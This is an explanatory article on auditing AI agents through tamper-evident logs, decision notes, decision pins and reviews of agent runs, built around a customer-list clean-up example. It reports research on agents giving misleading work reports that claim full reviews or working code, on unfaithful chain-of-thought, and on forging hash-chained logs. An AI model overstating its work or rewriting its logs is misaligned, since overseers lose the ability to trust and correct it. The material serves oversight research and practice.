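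Finally, someone who controls the whole log can rebuild it. In the three-entry example, the forger would need to recalculate two digests. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log that agree up to some point and then differ. Each version is a valid chain by itself, so checking the chain detected none of the ten forks.

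### Anchoring the log outside

The partial remedy is *anchoring*, which means regularly giving the latest digest to someone who can't change the log and whom the log's keeper can't control. The manager could have the harness email the last digest and the number of entries to the firm's accountant every evening. If the accountant holds "3 entries, e2b6" and someone later cuts off entry 3, the log will end with 7c09, which won't match the accountant's record. If someone instead rebuilds the chain from entry 2 onwards, the log will end with some other digest, which won't match either.

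*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists more formal options, including trusted timestamp services, public logs that anyone can inspect, and blockchains. It also warns that if the firm keeps the second log itself, outsiders still have to trust the firm.

Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, combines each batch of entries into one digest and publishes it on a public blockchain. With the digests published, they detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in their tests. They estimate that publishing digests for 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. They recommend this mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on who should keep the digests. For a firm's internal audits, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite, and the manager has no obvious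 need for more.

Anchoring protects only entries made before the last digest went out. If the accountant gets a digest each evening, someone can still rewrite that afternoon's entries unnoticed before it is sent. If the agent makes one entry a second and the harness anchors every 100, entries are exposed for less than two minutes. Anchoring also doesn't preserve the log. If the firm loses its only copy, the accountant can use the digest to prove that a log existed but not to recover it. And if the harness writes a false entry, anchoring can confirm its date but won't reveal that it is false.

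### Comparing the log with other records

To find missing entries, the manager needs a record that the agent's harness doesn't write. Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. Every email in the agent's log should appear in the mail server's log, and every email the server sent for the agent should appear in the agent's log. If the agent's log has 8 emails and the server sent 9, one bypassed the harness. Comparing the agent's log with the customer database's change history in the same way would catch a merge the agent made through a script.

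This works only for actions that have to pass through the second system. If the agent has also found a password for the firm's newsletter service, the mail server's log won't show what it sent from there.

For most firms, these comparisons are probably more useful than a blockchain, because forging a log takes intent, while an entry can go missing just because a developer forgot to connect a new tool.

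### The cost of logging, and what remains without a log

Logging takes little time or storage. Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, so the 148 calls of the clean-up would need about 76 kilobytes. The program Aegis also scans each call for risks, applies the firm's rules and signs the record so that outsiders can verify it. Nian and colleagues report that it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model usually takes at least a second to reply, so users wouldn't notice either delay.

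Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but they counted security flaws rather than gaps in logs, so their results don't show how many of the six projects keep a usable log.

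If a log has disappeared, an investigator can sometimes work out some of what happened from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, it still identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. They developed this method, Aegis and the scanner themselves, and nobody else has yet repeated the results. The pattern also has to be in the text from the start, and it shows only who wrote something, so the manager couldn't use it to find out which customers the agent had archived.

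## Finding the judgement calls in the record

The log entry for call 112 shows that the agent archived customer 731, when it did so and on whose authority, but not that it took "inactive" to mean "no order in the last twelve months". The entries for the other 49 archived customers leave this out too. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a record of tool calls can't show whether an agent sent an email because the user wanted it or because the agent guessed that she would want it.

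People who give agents long tasks often run into this gap. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers. Some of their agents ran for more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 interviewees had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an experiment had used 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another checked that the agent had followed the plan, and only later found an error in how it had done so.

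The manager could infer the agent's choice from its actions, read what it wrote about its reasoning, or have the harness require a decision note when the agent makes the choice.

### Inferring the choice from the actions

Suppose all 50 archived customers last ordered before 5 October 2025, and everyone still on the active list has ordered since. A twelve-month cut-off is the obvious explanation, but the agent might have looked at invoices instead of orders. The manager can't tell which test the agent used if both pick out the same customers this month, even though they might pick out different ones next month. If the agent used a script and the harness saved it, she can read the cut-off there.

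*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes this kind of inference on a larger scale. Agents carried out a statistical analysis that many human teams had already done, and the researchers searched the agents' code and results for text patterns that revealed each choice. They used only the code to identify which countries each analysis included, because the design documents also named countries the agents had left out. The researchers knew what to look for because they had a catalogue of 193 entries from the earlier study of human teams. The manager has no such catalogue, and she most needs to find the choices she hasn't thought of.

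### Reading the agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and the harness can save it. If the agent wrote that it would treat customers with no order in twelve months as inactive, the manager knows which test it meant to apply. The text is less reliable as an explanation of why the agent chose that test. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the choice. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), reasoning can be unfaithful because the model states reasons that weren't its real ones or leaves out reasons that mattered.

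Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer and include steps that didn't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that invented a derivation to support a hinted answer, and others that corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests that this happens because training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which it can do without accurately describing how it got there.

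*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two 2025 studies which found that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task well. An agent doesn't need written steps to choose a twelve-month cut-off, so its stated reason for that choice is probably less reliable, although these experiments didn't test how agents interpret loosely worded tasks.

The agent might write that twelve months is standard practice when it really chose that period because the database has a column for orders in the past year. The manager needs only the cut-off to decide which customers to restore, and she can check it against the list. She should give the stated reason less weight.

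If she reads only the agent's final report, she will miss much more. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's work on 37 coding tasks and had a model write 4,799 questions about it, on topics such as failures, risks and decisions. A model that read only the agent's reports to the user scored 52.0%, one that read the full record scored 92.7%, and the agent scored 93.6% when asked directly. The information was usually available, but the manager can't ask about a cut-off if she doesn't know there is one.

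Two people who checked a sample of the missing information found that the largest share, 55% to 59%, concerned things the report had mentioned in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not that the agent had written two test scripts, or what each did. "I archived inactive customers" is a similarly bare mention. Adding a bare mention of the missing fact didn't improve the scores. Adding specific evidence raised them by about 19 points more than a bare mention did, though some of that evidence overlapped with the answers.

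Reports can also overstate what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on those runs were misleading, because they claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

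### Writing a note when the choice is made

The harness could require a decision note before the first tool call that depends on a choice. The agent archived customers in calls 91 to 140, so before call 91 it might have written:

| Field | Decision note |
|---|---|
| Open question | Which customers count as inactive? |
| Source | "Clean up the customer list", which doesn't define it |
| Interpretation chosen | No order since 5 October 2025 |
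| Alternatives rejected | (a) No order in 24 months; (b) no order in 12 months and no current contract |
| Effect | 50 customers archived, compared with 31 under (a) and 38 under (b) |
| Reason given | Twelve months is a common cut-off |
| Calls covered | 91 to 140 |
| To undo | Restore the archived status from snapshot 2 |

With this note, the manager can see that customer 731, who last ordered in August 2025 and has a two-year contract, would have stayed active under either alternative.

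She can check the note by having the harness run the stated test on snapshot 2, which should find the same 50 customers. If it finds 53, the agent spared three for a reason the note leaves out. The harness can also check the counts for the alternatives, but it can't check the reason the note gives.

*Brain API* (2026) describes a system whose records include the options it rejected and why. Its developers posed six questions an auditor might ask, and found that they could answer all six from these records but only two from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals. That result follows largely from the design, since two of the questions were about alternatives, which the ordinary log never contains.

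The agent should write the note when it makes the judgement call, because details get lost later. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents question a simulated customer and then write up the requirements. Of the 4,122 facts the customer disclosed, 874 (21.2%) never reached the final document. The figure is rough, because a model did the labelling and a human check matched only 71% to 82% of its labels. In one run, an agent found four questions the customer had never settled, including when to start and stop the response-time timer, and recorded them as undecided. An agent that has to proceed without an answer could write the same kind of entry and add its best guess.

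The form should specify what information to include. When Xu and colleagues added a general summary to the agent's reports, readers could answer only 3.1% of the questions whose answers they couldn't infer. A structured summary raised this to 28.1%, and one that targeted the kinds of information most often missing raised it to 60.2%. The better summaries were also longer, and in a separate comparison of reports of equal total length, targeting had no detectable advantage over an ordinary rewrite.

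Named decisions may also help people understand what they have approved. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested Aporia, a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a design and keeps the answers in an editable list. Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, then described from memory what their code did. Of the details they described, 4.7% were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. But they had made most of the listed decisions themselves, which may have helped more than having a list. A manager who reads an agent's notes the next morning might remember less.

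### Open questions that nobody notices

An agent can write a note only if it recognizes that it has a choice. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) tested how often such choices are detected in small programming tasks. Each of the 40 tasks is to write a short function, with one question deliberately left open. For example, a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius doesn't specify what to do with a negative radius. Mitsui paired every task with two reference programs that differ only on that question. Running a test on both programs shows whether it distinguishes the two interpretations, so nobody has to judge that themselves.

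Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks. In 42.7% of the sets, a program could pass every test whichever of the two interpretations it followed. This share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model.

Mitsui then asked a model to check the finished work for possible departures from what the user intended, in 30 reviews covering ten of the tasks. Given the request, tests and program, the model named the planted question in only 4 of the 30. When it reviewed the request for open questions instead, it named the planted one in all 30. It also listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted question. The others might have been real ambiguities, but a person would still have had to read them.

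For the customer list, this suggests giving a model the instruction "clean up the customer list" and the names of the database fields, and asking what they leave undecided, before showing it any of the agent's work. Otherwise, the choices in the agent's program may look like part of the task.

### Decision pins

To turn a vague worry into a choice that a person can make quickly, Mitsui proposes a record called a *decision pin*. It has three parts: the open question $d$, an input $x$ on which two interpretations give different results, and the result $v$ that a person chose. The sphere example works as follows:

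1. A model lists the open questions, including what to do with a negative radius.
2. It writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that question. One rejects a negative radius and the other uses it as given.
3. It proposes an input, and the software runs both programs on it. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both, so it is useless here. A radius of −2 gives an error in one and −33.51 in the other, so the software keeps it.
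4. A person sees the two results and picks one.
5. The software stores the pin, gives it to the model as an instruction for later work, and runs it as a test on the finished program.

Mitsui tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model found an input that separated the two reference programs in 37 of the 40 tasks. Some of these inputs were not usable as pins. One separated the programs only because one of them had a bug, and another only because they raised different kinds of error. That left usable pins for 34 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 with GPT-5.5. Writing and running the throwaway programs added six tasks for one model and one for the other, compared with having the model name the question and suggest an input.

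Mitsui also used the pins to classify 703 programs that the models had written without seeing the pins. The results matched those of the benchmark's own test for 96% to 97% of the programs. All 24 disagreements came from three tasks, and the benchmark was wrong in some of them. In four cases, a program crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin misclassified the crash as a deliberate refusal.

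A similar pin could settle how to treat customers with contracts. The agent would write one query that archives every customer with no order in twelve months, and another that does the same but leaves out those with a current contract. It would run both on the snapshot and find that they give different results for customer 731. The manager would see the customer's record with two outcomes, "archived" and "stays active", and choose the second. She may find that easier than defining "inactive" in general.

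This extends Mitsui's results, which cover short functions with one planted question each. The study's only author used Claude to run the experiments and draft the paper, and repaired five tasks and removed three after seeing early results. The study didn't measure how much work the choices would be for people. Only 37% to 40% of the questions that passed the check were about the planted question, so a person would have more choices to make than the 40 tasks suggest.

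### Rules that leave their scope open

Mitsui also compared pins with ordinary written rules. Of the tasks where the model would otherwise have chosen differently, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly followed the written rule in 9 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 10 of 11. Both failures involved a rule that invalid input must raise an error. The rule didn't specify whether two lists of different lengths, or the number 0, counted as invalid, and the models usually decided they didn't.

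The same rule also caused harm by applying too widely. Another rule required the models to preserve the type of number a user supplied, so a function given 3.5 should have returned 29.75. With that rule alone, both models wrote a function that returned 29.75. With all twelve of Mitsui's rules in the prompt, both wrote one that rejected 3.5 as invalid. The invalid-input rule was the only single rule whose removal fixed the problem. Mitsui asked each model five times which rules conflicted with the one about number types, and neither ever named the invalid-input rule, though running the function on 3.5 revealed the conflict immediately.

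The models followed pins in all 210 attempts, but each pin included the case that Mitsui then tested. On different inputs, pins never did worse than the general rules. In the 19 comparisons that included a written rule that stated its scope ("if the lengths differ, raise an error"), that rule did as well as the pin. The benefit therefore seems to come from stating the scope, which a decision note can do in words. A pin has the advantage that software can also run it as a test.

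Mitsui had hoped to test whether rerunning every stored pin would catch conflicts as rules accumulate, but the tasks shared no code and produced too few conflicts to tell.

### Why running the task again may not expose the choice

Another way to look for hidden choices is to run the agent several times on copies of the list and compare the results. If some runs archive 50 customers and others 31, the instruction must have been unclear, though it may be unclear even if every run archives the same 50.

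Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with three models on programming tasks that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They ran each task ten times and compared how the resulting programs behaved. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague versions of one set of basic tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. In 23% to 55% of these tasks, the ten programs agreed but all failed the original tests.

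In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The model returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. A model can consistently interpret a request one way even when a person could reasonably interpret it another way.

More runs help only if the model sometimes chooses the other interpretation. If it does so with probability $\epsilon$ in each run, the chance that $k$ runs all miss it is

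$$(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

If the model chooses an interpretation a tenth of the time, ten runs have a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of missing it. If it chooses the interpretation 1% of the time, it takes about 300 runs to be 95% sure of catching it. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running each of their 378 basic tasks that many times would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for a single run of each. If the model never chooses an interpretation, no number of runs will reveal it.

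The same problem affects systems that ask the user a question only when several runs disagree. In a simulation with one model, such a system gave a wrong answer without asking anything on between 11% and 49.7% of the vague tasks, depending on the task set. Even when it did ask, the question could be about a minor difference between two wrong programs.

These were older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones may vary either more or less. Using different models might also help. Mitsui cites a study in which two programs for an ambiguous task differed on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them. Mitsui's pins don't depend on such differences appearing by chance.

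### When later work builds on a mistake

A wrong choice can do more harm if the agent's next task depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 real software projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether its work was correct. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given separately, but only 51% of the sequences ended with code that passed all the hidden tests.

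The agents built on their own code nearly as well as on code written by people when hidden tests had confirmed the earlier work. But when the earlier work contained a mistake that nobody had caught, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents usually considered a request finished when their own tests passed, and those tests had often missed the mistake. They rarely found it later, and by the end they had fixed only 14% to 33% of the failing tests.

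Having another model review the work didn't solve the problem. The ten models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished program was correct. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and others rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reporting only that verification had failed and allowing one repair attempt per failed request raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%.

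Cuadron and Gupta counted failures on hidden tests, where the specification determines what is correct, but didn't study choices between reasonable interpretations. Such choices may be harder to catch, since no test exists until somebody has decided what the instruction meant. If the agent's next job is to send an autumn offer to every active customer, customer 731 won't get one, and nothing in that job will look wrong. The manager should therefore resolve the note on inactivity before she starts the mailing.

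### Which choices deserve a note

An agent makes so many small choices that notes on all of them would be as hard to review as the log. A choice deserves a note if another interpretation was reasonable, that interpretation would have led to a different outcome, and someone would care about the difference. The table applies this test to the customer list, with invented counts.

| Choice | Reasonable alternative | Records that would differ | Would someone care? | Write a note? |
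|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge customers with the same name and phone number | Require the same email address | 22 merges | Yes, it can combine two people | Yes |
| Archive after 12 months without an order | Spare customers with a contract | 12 customers | Yes, they stop getting offers | Yes |
| Keep the newer of two addresses | Keep the one on the last invoice | 14 customers | Yes, parcels may go astray | Yes |
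| Email customers to confirm an address | Leave customers alone | 8 customers | Yes, nobody can recall the emails | Yes |
| Count twelve months from today | Count from the start of the month | None | No | No |
| Keep the lower record number in a merge | Keep the higher one | 90 merges | Only if other systems use the numbers | Probably not |

The harness can often check the second condition by running both interpretations on a snapshot and counting the records that differ. A choice that makes no difference to October's list may matter for November's, so the harness should repeat the check each time.

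Judging whether someone would care is harder to automate. Xu and colleagues had two models label questions about an agent's work as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions, and the models agreed on 86.6% of the 187 questions that both labelled. That suggests a model could make a first selection, but the researchers didn't ask supervisors whether the labels were right. The manager could correct the selection by marking notes she found pointless and adding choices she wished she had seen.

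The agent shouldn't apply the test alone, because it will leave out any choice it doesn't recognize. Before the work starts, a second model could list what the instruction leaves open. The harness would then compare that list with the agent's notes. If the list includes "which address to keep" and no note covers it, the harness can prompt the agent to report which address it kept, then check the answer against the merged records.

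## Reviewing the agent's choices after the fact

Letting an agent act first only works if someone later finds enough of its mistakes. The cost example for the customer list assumed that reviewers find 80% of mistakes. In three experiments on reviewing finished work, people found 30% to 65% of them, and they were often confident in work that contained an error.

### How many errors people find

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies in which employees of a large technology firm, 12 per study, checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, they had the agent's usual record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated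 it, and only three of those participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them about the assumption, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so this ranking is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The sales manager could easily make the same mistake. The outline "Find duplicates, merge them, archive inactive customers, confirm addresses" probably describes what she would have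 done herself, and it doesn't show that the agent merged a mother with her daughter.

The third study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The differences below are in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. About 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

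| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' $g$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With so few participants, only the rise in misplaced confidence is distinguishable from chance, and only barely. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

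Green check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The new display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. A list of decision notes could have the same effect if the harness marks each one as "checked". It would be safer for the reviewer to add that mark.

### Checking the wrong thing

Programmers did no better in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied automatic checks in two, and passed them despite containing an error in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

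Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
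| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the remaining two errors without this kind of targeted checking.)

Most of the failures happened because people checked something that couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would show this, but testing a charge of 100 with a refund of 100 would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, the manager could open ten archived customers at random and find nothing odd. She would learn more from one customer whom two definitions of "inactive" classify differently, such as customer 731 with the two-year contract.

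Feedback seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half they chose better checks but didn't check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Such a drop would be a serious problem for anyone reviewing an agent that is nearly always right.

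Programmers who rated themselves beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden errors, while those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of customer records, the best reviewer is someone in the sales team who knows the customers, even if they have never used an agent.

### What a diagram of the work shows and hides

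A better display can help reviewers when it makes the error visible. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the log of a finished run into a diagram, with a box for each operation and lines showing where data goes next. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that each contained one error. They judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions when they had only a chat window and the agent's output, and in 15 of 23 when they also had the diagram, though the benefit depended on the error.

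| Error | Found without the diagram | Found with it | What the diagram showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Lines leading to the wrong outputs |
| The prompt left out a third sheet, meant for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 | Two branches where there should be three |
| The agent looked up existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 | A missing line between two steps, which most people overlooked |
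| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Almost nothing, since every step was in place |

The groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense. A diagram shows when a step is missing or connected to the wrong place, but not when the agent makes a bad judgement within a step that looks normal. The mistaken merges were bad judgements, so a diagram of the clean-up would look correct, with one box that finds duplicates and another that merges them. To see the problem, the manager needs the decision note and the records themselves.

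The review method also mattered. People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results and assumed the agent had done its job. People who compared sources, such as by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to compare sources and more likely to be right. Still, comparing a merged record with the two originals in the snapshot takes a minute, and no other check easily replaces it.

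With the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured for approval prompts, running merges first and reviewing them later was better than asking first if review found more than 16% of the errors. Every group of reviewers here did better than that, but they worked in sessions where errors were common and checking was a large part of the job. Approval prompts also did much better in sessions like that, and compared with those results, review would have to find between 51% and 85% of the errors for running first to be better. None of the review experiments tested people on a long record in which one choice in 200 was bad.

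### Whether people should take part instead

Some researchers see such results as a reason to give up on later review. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions instead. PISTA, their spreadsheet agent, pauses at each consequential step and lets the user try alternatives on a separate branch.

Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent. Their explanations of what the agent had done included an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it. They also found slightly more problems with PISTA, 2.12 per session against 1.75, and several described errors they wouldn't have thought to look for. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it, so although taking part clearly improved people's understanding, the study doesn't show that it improved the work. One participant trusted PISTA more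 and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and wrote a summary, so the results can't show whether reviewing decision notes would have worked as well. The tasks were also short enough to finish in 15 minutes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that someone has to judge its actions while it runs. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise a capable system get less practice at the task, lose track of the details and become quicker to accept what they see. This leaves them least prepared when something goes wrong. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

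Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because people lose the attention and skill they need to use an explanation. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so it is still unclear how fast this happens to people who oversee agents.

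If Mitchell and colleagues are right about fatigue, it is also a problem for managers who take part in the agent's decisions. A manager who has to consider 148 steps in turn will tire at least as quickly as one who reads four notes the next morning. One remedy they suggest is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before a person reviews it all together.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers seldom monitored their coding agents in real time. They mostly reviewed the results later by comparing versions of the code, running tests or asking another model to judge the code. Later review is almost the only option for a 19-hour run, like some of those in the *Atlas* interviews.

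Later review works best when the run is long and the errors are easy to reverse. The manager loses little by finding a bad merge on Tuesday instead of Monday, as long as nobody has used the record in between. She can also judge a choice by its results. For example, reading the names of the 50 customers it archived may change her mind about a twelve-month cut-off that had sounded sensible. She still has to be involved before the agent sends the emails or makes any choice that much of the later work depends on.

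Showing the rule behind a group of changes, as PISTA does, would help in either case. When one formula changes 500 cells, PISTA shows the user the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. A reviewer of the customer list should likewise see the one test used to find duplicates, with the 90 merges listed beneath it.

### Models as reviewers

The manager could have a second model read the log for her. Most research on this tests only whether a model can find the step that caused a failure when it has been told that the run failed.

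In early tests, models were poor at finding the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The paper tested three methods for having a model identify them, and Shah and Kathrotia note that the best method found the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

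Scores for locating an agent's error depend on which step people marked as the error, and a model can sometimes score well without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on three sets of airline and retail tasks, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. None of the trained methods in the comparison did better. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids disputed labels by creating the errors on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's developers inserted one controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They built 12,326 failed runs this way.

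Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, went further and tested whether a diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The test then goes as follows:

1. The software restores the exact state from before that step.
2. It carries out the proposed action, and the original agent continues alone from there. This happens five times.
3. As a control, the software does the same five times with the agent's original action.
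4. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the old one.

The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued a series of refunds and then sent an email that didn't meet the requirements. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a better email, which led to success in four or five of the five attempts, compared with one for the original. Three models went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order, which worked in one to three attempts. The last model changed the amount of the final refund, only one step away from the best answer. All five attempts then failed, although three had succeeded with the original amount.

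Across 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the weakest by 32.3. The differences between models were too uncertain for a reliable ranking, and Anthropic's models ran below their highest reasoning effort. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures. Always choosing the last step no longer helped and cut one model's score from 45.2 to 28.1. These results are far better than 14.2%, but the two tests measure different things. A repair can work without fixing the original cause. Two thirds of the failures also came from a single small model.

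Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but it could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail. Four of the five also took the after-the-fact test, so their results on the same 62 failures can be compared. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points after the fact but only 30.6 live. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and have the agent read a document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The other three models showed no clear difference. These models therefore did no better live, but when they reviewed runs after the fact, they knew that something had gone wrong.

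The manager usually doesn't know that. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models judging whether a finished program was correct were right only 53% of the time. ReplayRCA also relies on a program that can identify the correct final state, down to the cent. No program can determine whether a customer with a two-year contract is inactive until the manager has decided. For now, a model is probably more useful for tracing a complaint back to the choice that caused it than for declaring that a run contains no bad choices. When the daughter calls, the model can search the log for the merge, the test that produced it and the other records the same test affected.

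### A review procedure

The manager has limited time, so she should spend most of it where mistakes are costly or affect many records, and sample the rest. For the October clean-up, that could work like this:

1. **Decide first.** Before she opens the agent's notes, she writes down her own definitions of a duplicate and an inactive customer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment because people tend to settle on the first answer they see.
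2. **Review every high-stakes action.** She reads all 8 emails while they are still drafts.
3. **Review every decision note above a threshold.** She might choose ten records. Three notes qualify, because another reasonable interpretation would have changed 22 merges, 14 addresses and 12 archivings. For each note, she opens some of the records on which the interpretations disagree and compares them with the snapshot and her instruction.
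4. **Sample the rest at random.** The harness should draw the sample, since a person tends to pick familiar customers and the agent shouldn't choose what gets checked.
5. **Include some planted errors**, to measure how much the reviewer misses.

If she finds a bad choice in the sample, she should check everything else that depends on it. One wrong merge could be an isolated mistake, or it could come from a test that also gave the wrong result for twenty other pairs.

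A small sample is weaker than it may seem. In 68 of the 90 merges, the two records also shared an email address, so they would go into the random sample. If 2 of the 68 are wrong and she checks 20, the chance that she sees at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{48}{68}\times\frac{47}{67}\approx 50\%.$$

She could check all 68 in an afternoon. Sampling matters more for a firm whose agents make thousands of small choices a month.

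### What a random sample can show

Suppose a share $p$ of the choices are bad, and a reviewer who looks at a bad one notices it with probability $s$. If the reviewer checks $n$ random choices from a large number, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-ps)^n.$$

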